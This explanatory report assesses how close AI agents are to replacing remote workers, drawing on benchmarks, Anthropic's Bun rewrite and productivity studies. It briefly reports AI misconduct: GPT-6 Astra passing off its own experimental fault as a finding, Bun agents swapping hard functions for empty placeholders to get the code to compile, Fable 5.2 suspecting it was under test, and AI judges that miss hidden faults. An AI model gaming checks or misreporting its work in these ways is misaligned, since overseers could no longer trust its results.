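OpenAI also claims that the co-workers learn from experience. They build memories from past interactions, and the platform evaluates their work so that managers and agents can see what is going well. The announcement gives no measurement of how much an agent improves. A customer could easily test this by giving the same week's work to an agent with six months of memories and to a new copy of the same model without them, then having someone mark the results without knowing which was which.

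Each agent in Frontier has its own identity and permissions. According to The Decoder, one system manages access for both human employees and agents. This is the part of Frontier that most resembles hiring someone. It lets a company see which agent opened a file and withdraw that agent's access, but it doesn't ensure that an agent uses its access sensibly.

OpenAI reports impressive results, but they are hard to assess. It says agents cut one manufacturer's production planning from six weeks to a day and, in another case, cut the time to find the cause of a failed hardware test from about four hours to a few minutes. OpenAI doesn't name the companies or describe how they measured the change. Finding the cause of a failed test is also one defined task within an engineer's job, so that example is better evidence that agents are very useful tools than that they can work as colleagues.

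OpenAI says companies are held back by how they build and run agents, not by the intelligence of the models. It has an interest in saying so because it sells both the models and the platform, Frontier. If OpenAI is right, Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about integration even where he was right about ability. OpenAI acknowledges that connecting each agent to scattered data and complicated permissions often becomes a separate project. Frontier is supposed to end that by working with the systems a company already has, and OpenAI sends its own engineers to work beside the customer's staff. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how long an installation takes or when the engineers can leave.

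## How much paid remote work can agents complete?

Freelance work is a good test for agents because clients already buy it online from people they have never met. The Remote Labor Index is a collection of real freelance projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of them to a standard that human judges thought a client would accept. A year earlier, the best agent completed 2.5%. This is the best evidence so far for Aschenbrenner's claim about remote jobs. But the index leaves out all contact with the client, and half of its projects take a person less than a day and a half. On tasks that Epoch AI took from its own staff's work, the leading models still produce work that somebody has to fix.

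### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. According to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the team recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way and rejected more than half. The final set has 240 projects, about 40 of which the team commissioned or found elsewhere online.

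Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work a professional delivered. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including architecture, product design and data analysis. They took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours. The median price was $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

A few very long projects pull the average up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the completion times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. With that mean and median, about 18% of the projects should have taken longer than a 40-hour week, and only 2% or 3% longer than a working month. The index therefore contains very few projects of the weeks-long kind that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

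Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority finds the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. A second freelancer given the same briefs would presumably lose some of these comparisons too, so an agent could be as good as a typical professional and still score well below 100%.

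Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because the best agent at the time finished only 2.5% of the projects, and evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed every time. The team expected agreement to fall as the agents' work improved and more decisions became close.

The index excludes jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that require working in a team, such as project management. It also excludes physical work, work whose results take months to appear and work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser. The last exclusion rules out back-end programming, which probably lowers the agents' scores because they are good at programming. Excluding work with clients and colleagues probably raises their scores.

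### From brief to verdict

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with the rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The freelancer had a photograph of the ring and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model with photorealistic images in rose gold and yellow gold.

For the July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave this job to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Each model had up to 24 hours on a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D design. A second agent, the critic, then opened the files and compared them with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

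Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models. But the Center for AI Safety looked closely at the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, found their design rounded and low-effort, and concluded that the ring was not acceptable as finished work.

That ring counts the same as an empty file in the automation rate. A real client might have asked for better prongs and been happy with the second version, but the index doesn't allow for revisions. Evaluators also compare pairs of agents and decide whose work is closer to acceptable, to measure progress short of success.

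### From 6 projects to 99

The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which the last column shows.

| When | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

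Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, which is 35 successes out of 218 projects. Evaluators had judged only those 218 when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The later figure of 15.8% is 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently completed three of the remaining 22.

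Anthropic's product page for the new model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the 41.3% figure but doesn't identify who ran the test. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the same figure from the index's public leaderboard of November 10. Scale AI runs the human evaluations for the index, so the figure isn't only Anthropic's claim.

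Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 17.1%. Only ten projects separate these four models, too few to rank them with much confidence. Fable 5.2 completed 48 more projects than Opus 5.5, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. Without Fable 5.2, the best score would have risen by only about five percentage points since July.

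The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this has to stop soon, because a percentage can't go above 100. The odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) are better for extrapolation because they have no upper limit.

In just over a year, the best agent's odds of completing a project rose 27-fold, from one success for every 39 failures to about one for every 1.4. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would complete 90% of the projects around September 2027, before the forecast's deadline. That date is very rough because it depends heavily on one model, and the remaining projects may be much harder than those agents have already completed.

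### How much of the gain came from better models?

Part of the rise came from changes in the test. In 2025, agents on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* could spend at most $30 on each project, and many ran in a general-purpose scaffold. By July 2026, the Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, scaffolds that programmers use every day, with an added tool for controlling the screen. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety says the critic, which was also new, improved results but doesn't say by how much.

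Running an older model in the new set-up would separate the two effects, but the July update includes no such run. The scores still put a rough limit on the set-up's effect. Opus 4.6 completed 10 projects before the change, and Opus 4.8 completed 20 after it. The new set-up could explain all of that doubling, but Fable 5.2 then completed five times as many projects as Opus 4.8. Better models must therefore account for most of the overall increase, unless the set-up changed a great deal again by November. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2's score at "high effort" but gives no scaffold or budget alongside it.

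Other tests suggest that the newest model improved more at design than at legal work. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Fable 5.2 scored 83% with tools, compared with 65% for the best earlier Claude model, according to thezvi. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the best Claude score rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of visual and 3D work, so a large improvement in design could sharply raise a model's score on it without a similar improvement in law or accounting.

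### Would a client save money?

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much less the whole set of projects would cost if a client used the cheapest acceptable version of each. If an agent fails, the client pays the human price for that project. This overstates the savings because it ignores what the client spent on the failed attempt and the time spent finding out that it failed.

The professionals' work cost $143,991 in total. Trying an agent on all 240 projects at $150 each would add as much as $36,000. If an agent completed 15.8% of the projects, as Fable 5 did, and those projects were of average value, the client would save about $23,000 on professionals and lose money overall. At 41.3%, the client would save about $59,000, which is more than the agent would cost.

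But agents may complete mainly the cheaper projects. Manus's six successes in 2025 were worth $1,720, or $287 each, when the average project cost about $600. If Fable 5.2's 99 successes were also worth $287 each, they would save only about $28,000. The actual cost may be below the $150 limit, so the result could be better than in either calculation.

### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems found in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Some deliverables had several problems. Poor quality affected 45.6% of them, and 35.7% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who needed eight minutes. Corrupt, empty or unusable files affected 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose appearance changed between views.

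The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data. Agents could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment, design a logo or write the code for an interactive chart. They did worse on work they had to check by looking at or playing with the result, as in architecture and game development.

These percentages are a year old and probably overstate how often current agents hand in empty files. The faults in the July examples were harder to spot. In one project, a client needed a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

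### Why AI judges overrate AI work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with a judge built from a leading AI agent. The judge opened both deliverables in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The team adjusted the judge's threshold on four earlier agents until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%.

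The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25%. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, compared with 8.33% for the human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help show which of two models is better, but not how much work either could take over.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the failure to the same weakness in computer use that limits the agents doing the work. To find the fake bathroom image, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its geometry, which it won't do if it handles the software badly. The older agents' failures may also have been easier to see. A threshold that catches crude drawings and missing files may still miss polished work with a hidden fault.

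The critic in the July set-up is also an AI judge, so it has the same weakness. It can send back work that doesn't match the brief, but it may approve work with faults it can't detect. This makes it risky for an employer to let one agent approve another's work, especially when the agents are new and the employer has checked only their predecessors' work.

### Are longer projects harder?

On METR's software tasks, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. In the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as human completion time increased.

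Whether agents could complete a job depended more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. Agents couldn't transcribe music or try out a fast-moving game, though either may take a professional little time. Current models can finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

This finding moderately supports the forecast, because it suggests that length alone won't stop agents across remote work as a whole. It doesn't show that long projects are as easy as short ones of the same kind. If the longer projects include more of the work that agents do well, the overall success rate can stay flat even though success falls with length within each field. The July models also completed only 15, 20 and 38 projects, so each length group contains few successes. The finding does mean that a time horizon measured on software can't be converted into a share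 of freelance jobs.

### Why 65% is a failed task

Epoch AI tested agents on work that its own employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It scored the results against the requirements it sets for human staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

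In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although the fault was in its own experiment. Even if the code ran and the report was clear, anyone who relied on the conclusion would be misled.

Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when Epoch asked it to design a graphic. Much of a designer's job is deciding what to leave out, and Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read, even though it had plenty of examples of the house style. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart.

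The 65% also doesn't mean that the agents saved 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues note that the agents may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Someone still has to find the mistakes, which in the pilot experiment meant understanding the set-up well enough to see why the runs had failed.

However, Epoch's average will understate how much of its staff's work agents can do if Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

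Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, but AI failed every task. He forecast then that this would change by the end of the decade.

### Why the scores differ so widely

GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements in Epoch's tasks but finished none of the tasks to the required standard. It completed 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference between test results depends on whether unfinished work earns credit. On OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the computer-use test, Fable 5.2 earns 89% of the available points but fully completes 55% of the tasks, according to thezvi.

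The same gap appears in Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with three levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 led in June 2026 with an average score of 42.8% and a pass rate of 24.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Most agents passed no tasks on the hardest level. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reports that Fable 5 also scored zero there.

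Fable 5 passed 22.0% of Agents' Last Exam overall, slightly less than GPT-5.5, but completed two and a half times as many Remote Labor Index projects as GPT-5.5 did. The choice of tasks can therefore reverse how two models rank. Scaffolds made less difference in this case, as GPT-5.5 passed between 21.1% and 24.0% of the exam with three scaffolds.

Agents do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, where tasks typically end in a single document and the agent gets the context it needs at the start. Mazeika and colleagues describe the models of 2025 as already close to human parity on it, at a time when the best agent could finish only 2.5% of the projects in their own benchmark. They attribute the difference to GDPval's focus on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. These tasks are among the things language models do best, and they don't require skills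 such as 3D modelling.

Recent scores on a variant called GDPval-AA are harder to interpret because they rank models against one another. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons, but it doesn't show whether a client would accept either model's work. Opus 5.5 still rates higher than Fable 5.2 on this test, according to thezvi, although Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects.

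APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, which the Remote Labor Index largely misses. The company Mercor ran Fable 5 on APEX-Agents before the model's release in June. The 65.5% in Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) comes from a separate software test and doesn't measure performance in those professions.

| Test | What the agent has to do | What the score measures | Leading result |
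|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project from a brief and files | Share of projects a client would accept | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Do work that Epoch's employees regularly do | Share of requirements met | 65%, October 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional tasks at three levels of difficulty | Share of tasks passed | 24.0%, June 2026 |
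| GDPval | Produce a document with the context supplied | Quality compared with a professional's | Close to parity, 2025 |

### How close is this to holding a job?

The Remote Labor Index tests work most like that of a freelancer who never speaks to clients. Upwork's clients have already done part of a manager's work by deciding what they need, describing it and collecting the files. Epoch's tasks leave more of this work to the agent, which has to gather context and exercise judgment, but they come from one small research organisation.

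These scores don't measure whether an agent would do better after a month with the same client. The 240 projects come from many different clients, so learning one client's taste couldn't raise an agent's score.

Vending-Bench tests continuous responsibility more directly by having an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs, which runs the test, described Fable 5.2's performance as disappointing. The model placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its stock and struggled with memory. It also recognised the test and suspected that customer complaints and supplier failures were traps, so it might be less cautious in a real business.

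## How far do agents do the work of software engineers?

Software has come closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than any other field. Agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, and in May 2026 they translated a program of more than half a million lines into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. But engineers still decide what to build, set up the checks that keep agents on course and judge whether the result is good enough to release. At one company, AI wrote about 90% of the code changes by April 2026, but the best estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about half, far less than the tenfold increase one might infer from that share.

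### Devin's first two years

Aschenbrenner's example of an early programming agent was Devin, which the start-up Cognition introduced in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench problems without help. A promotional video appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown reviewed the video and found that Devin hadn't done what the client asked for, and that some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had just written.

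Three researchers at the AI company Answer.AI used Devin for a month and published their results in January 2025. It succeeded at 3 of their 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. They couldn't predict which tasks would work, and Devin once spent more than a day on something impossible.

By November 2025, Cognition was reporting that customers accepted 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. It recommended Devin for jobs that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours and that had clear requirements and easily checked results. It acknowledged that Devin performed badly when the requirements changed partway through. Although these figures come from the seller, its advice suggests that Devin is useful for well-defined jobs but can't take over a project as a colleague could.

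### Porting Bun in eleven days

A much larger project followed in 2026. Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, using Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, has a compiler that rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. But Sumner estimated that moving Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could do little else.

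Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he had Claude do the rewrite. He isn't neutral, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

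He ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out work to agents and collect the results. In a typical one, an agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at that point none of the new code worked.

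The agents spent most of the next nine days getting it to work. They first fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked on making the new program pass Bun's existing tests. In two days they cut failing test files from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on May 14, after every test passed on all six platforms.

The work had several false starts. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared one copy of the code began undoing each other's work, so Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In both cases he corrected the instructions and left the agents to redo the code.

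The result appears good. Sumner reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version and introduced 19 known new ones, all since fixed. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. But Sumner did not consider the Rust version ready for general release when he merged it. On July 8, after 11 rounds of security review, it was still available only as a preview.

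### Was this weeks of independent work?

The port was certainly large enough. Sumner estimated that it replaced three engineer-years of work. Nobody has done the port by hand, so that estimate can't be checked, but even if it is several times too high, the project would still amount to months of work. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the computing cost about $165,000, or $55,000 for each estimated engineer-year.

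The agents worked less independently than the project's size suggests. Sumner chose the language, decided to translate everything at once and insisted that the new code follow the old closely. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows, read their output and had Claude change them when something went wrong. No single agent had to keep track of a month-long project, either, because much of the work consisted of short jobs that different agents could do at the same time, such as translating one file or repairing one failed test.

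But Claude also wrote the workflows that divided up the work, and it resolved circular dependencies in the code, which can't be done one file at a time. The whole project therefore shows more about what agents can do than a thousand separate one-hour tasks would. Sumner can fairly be described as the technical lead of a team whose work was done by agents.

The agents also used far more text than a person would to do work that Sumner valued at three years. They wrote 690 million tokens, including reviews and discarded drafts, which is about 55 years of full-time thinking at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute.

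Porting Bun from Zig to Rust suited the agents unusually well. The old program served as an exact specification, so nobody had to decide what the new one should do. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked unchanged on the Rust version. Compiler errors and failed tests gave the agents a list of what was left to fix.

Most of the new bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always runs that line, but Rust removes such checks from the version users receive, so the file was no longer added. The programmers' test version still worked, which made the bug easy to miss. Many more such mistakes would presumably have gone unnoticed in a project without a million ready-made checks.

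### What the laboratories count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their own work is done by agents. The companies choose what to measure, and outsiders can't see the underlying data, so the definitions matter a lot.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Elsewhere the share was much lower, at least until recently. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

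Claude may write a high share of the code but do a smaller share of the engineering. For example, an engineer may explain a change, reject Claude's first attempt and approve the second without writing a line of it. Anthropic says its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In a March poll, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's earlier risk report, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The same difficulty applies to this poll.

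Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent. In one such task, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little guidance, and it found the single setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

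Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The rapid rise is more informative than the exact percentage, which depends heavily on what the company counts as leading.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day its people worked. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay.

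Yet OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention on over half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours. That figure covers the six months to July, so they may need less help now, and an intervention may be as minor as answering an agent's question. Even so, if agents often need steering on a day-long task, they will probably need it several times on a month-long one. High-level planning still made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

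### What outsiders have measured

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

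METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers were no longer willing to do some of their tasks without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the real gain was probably larger.

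A longer study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The study measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

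The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, partly because of changes at the company other than AI. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came as the developer used it more. Nine months after starting, developers were producing about twice as much as before.

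The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is uncertain. The simplest method gives an average gain of 42% over all the months after developers adopted AI. Two other methods, which compare these developers only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted it, give 14% and 18%. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that keeps growing.

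The slow rise fits poorly with the idea of a drop-in worker. If agents fitted in like new colleagues, most of the gain should have come soon after each developer started using them. Developers may have needed months to learn how to use the tools, or the tools may have improved, since three new Claude models came out during the study. The data can't separate the two explanations.

The gain also depended on the age of the code. It was 44% in collections of code started since 2022 but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. That fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were old and the developers knew them well. Many large companies run mainly on old code, so their gains may be smaller than this company's overall gain. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it let its developers use AI without a spending limit.

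Their estimates are still close to the 1.5- to 2-fold speed-up on Aschenbrenner's slower path for 2026/27. But he was writing about AI research, and a count of pull requests doesn't show how quickly research advances.

### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. The table lists their figures with those from other studies. The studies cover different people and periods, so only the two rows from Demirer, Musolff and Yang are directly comparable with each other.

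| What changed | Source | Compared with before or without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | 8 times |
| Output, as staff estimate it | Anthropic | 4 times |
| Coding activity | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Up to 2.8 times |
| Pull requests per developer | He and colleagues | 1.46 times |
| Software releases | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | 1.3 times |

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If writing code takes a share f of an engineer's time and AI makes that part s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

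1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes a third of a software engineer's time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.43, and making it instantaneous speeds it up by a factor of 1.5. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to explain why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. To get a much larger gain, agents also have to speed up the rest of the work, such as working out what a customer needs or checking that a change is safe.

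Code review has become a bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from a person's first review to approval than others of similar size by the same author.

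The company therefore kept up partly by reviewing changes less closely. So far this hasn't caused an obvious fall in quality, since developers undid no larger a share of changes than before. But that measure doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to change in two years. Open-source projects have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?*, a 2026 study of these projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review.

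Agents can do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed code change, and calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. But Anthropic still describes human review as a bottleneck.

Agents also make it worthwhile to do some projects that would take people too long. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude nobody would have done it. Sumner says the same about porting Bun. Both projects improved products that people use but added no new ones, so a count of releases would mostly leave them out. Other code that agents make possible, such as a tool that one engineer uses for a week, may be of very little use to anyone else.

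### When no test can settle the answer

Bun's agents could always use failing tests to find what was wrong. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform without that help, using the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with a budget of $3,000 for the model and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

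They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet the agents did all the engineering, with human help only to fix their scaffold and give them access to accounts. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon when they failed. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although they judged neither paper good enough.

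Like Bun's agents, they had reviewers. A second agent read the drafts and recommended rejection in every round, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. Bun's agents could fix a memory error once reviewers found it. But when the reviewer said that an experiment couldn't support its conclusion, the agents writing the drafts needed to design a better experiment, and they mostly added caveats and made smaller claims instead.

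Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also had their own views on how to answer the questions, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They have not yet published results for Fable 5 or later models, which could well do better.

Agents do much better at research when somebody gives them a way to score their results. In an April experiment, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the winning method didn't transfer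 cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment directly by asking models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A Claude judge that could see how the work turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that can often improve on a bad decision would be a valuable adviser, but an engineer who let it make every decision would lose many good ones.

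Sumner's most important decision about Bun was of this kind. He chose to replace the Zig code all at once, although going piece by piece sounds safer, because he had once moved part of another tool from Go to Zig by hand and learned that doing everything at once worked better.

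## Have agents replaced remote workers in the wider economy?

Few employers have dismissed staff because an agent took over their jobs. But many companies that use agents heavily are hiring fewer people, and some have dropped outside contractors, who often worked remotely from abroad. Freelance sites have also lost many of their smallest jobs. National figures are harder to interpret because the most widely quoted surveys measure whether a company uses AI at all, and the best-known sign of lost jobs, among young workers, appeared before agents could do much.

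### The sonic boom

Aschenbrenner expected drop-in agents to produce a sudden jump in economic value, which he compared to a sonic boom. He thought the tedious work of integrating earlier models into companies might take longer than developing the drop-in agents. If so, the agents would arrive while most companies were still struggling to integrate earlier models, and those companies could skip the rest of that work.

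The tedious work of integrating AI into businesses has so far been as slow as Aschenbrenner expected. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the company's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude, among them law firms, hedge funds and a trucking company. They scored nearly 300 uses of AI by how valuable the business found them and how much the business had to change to get that value. The most valuable uses almost always required new processes, roles or reporting lines, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Aschenbrenner also described a race between integration and progress, and the Hungarian news site Qubit reports in *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) that some companies bought AI software that newer models overtook within months.

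Nobody can test the rest of his argument until an agent that needs little integration exists. He would expect no boom in 2026, and so would someone who thinks the boom will never come. The two views differ on whether each new generation of agents is easier to put to work than the last.

### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

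A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. He accepts that agents had become very good at programming, but says that no equivalent appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought the industry had overpredicted and preferred to speak of the decade of the agent.

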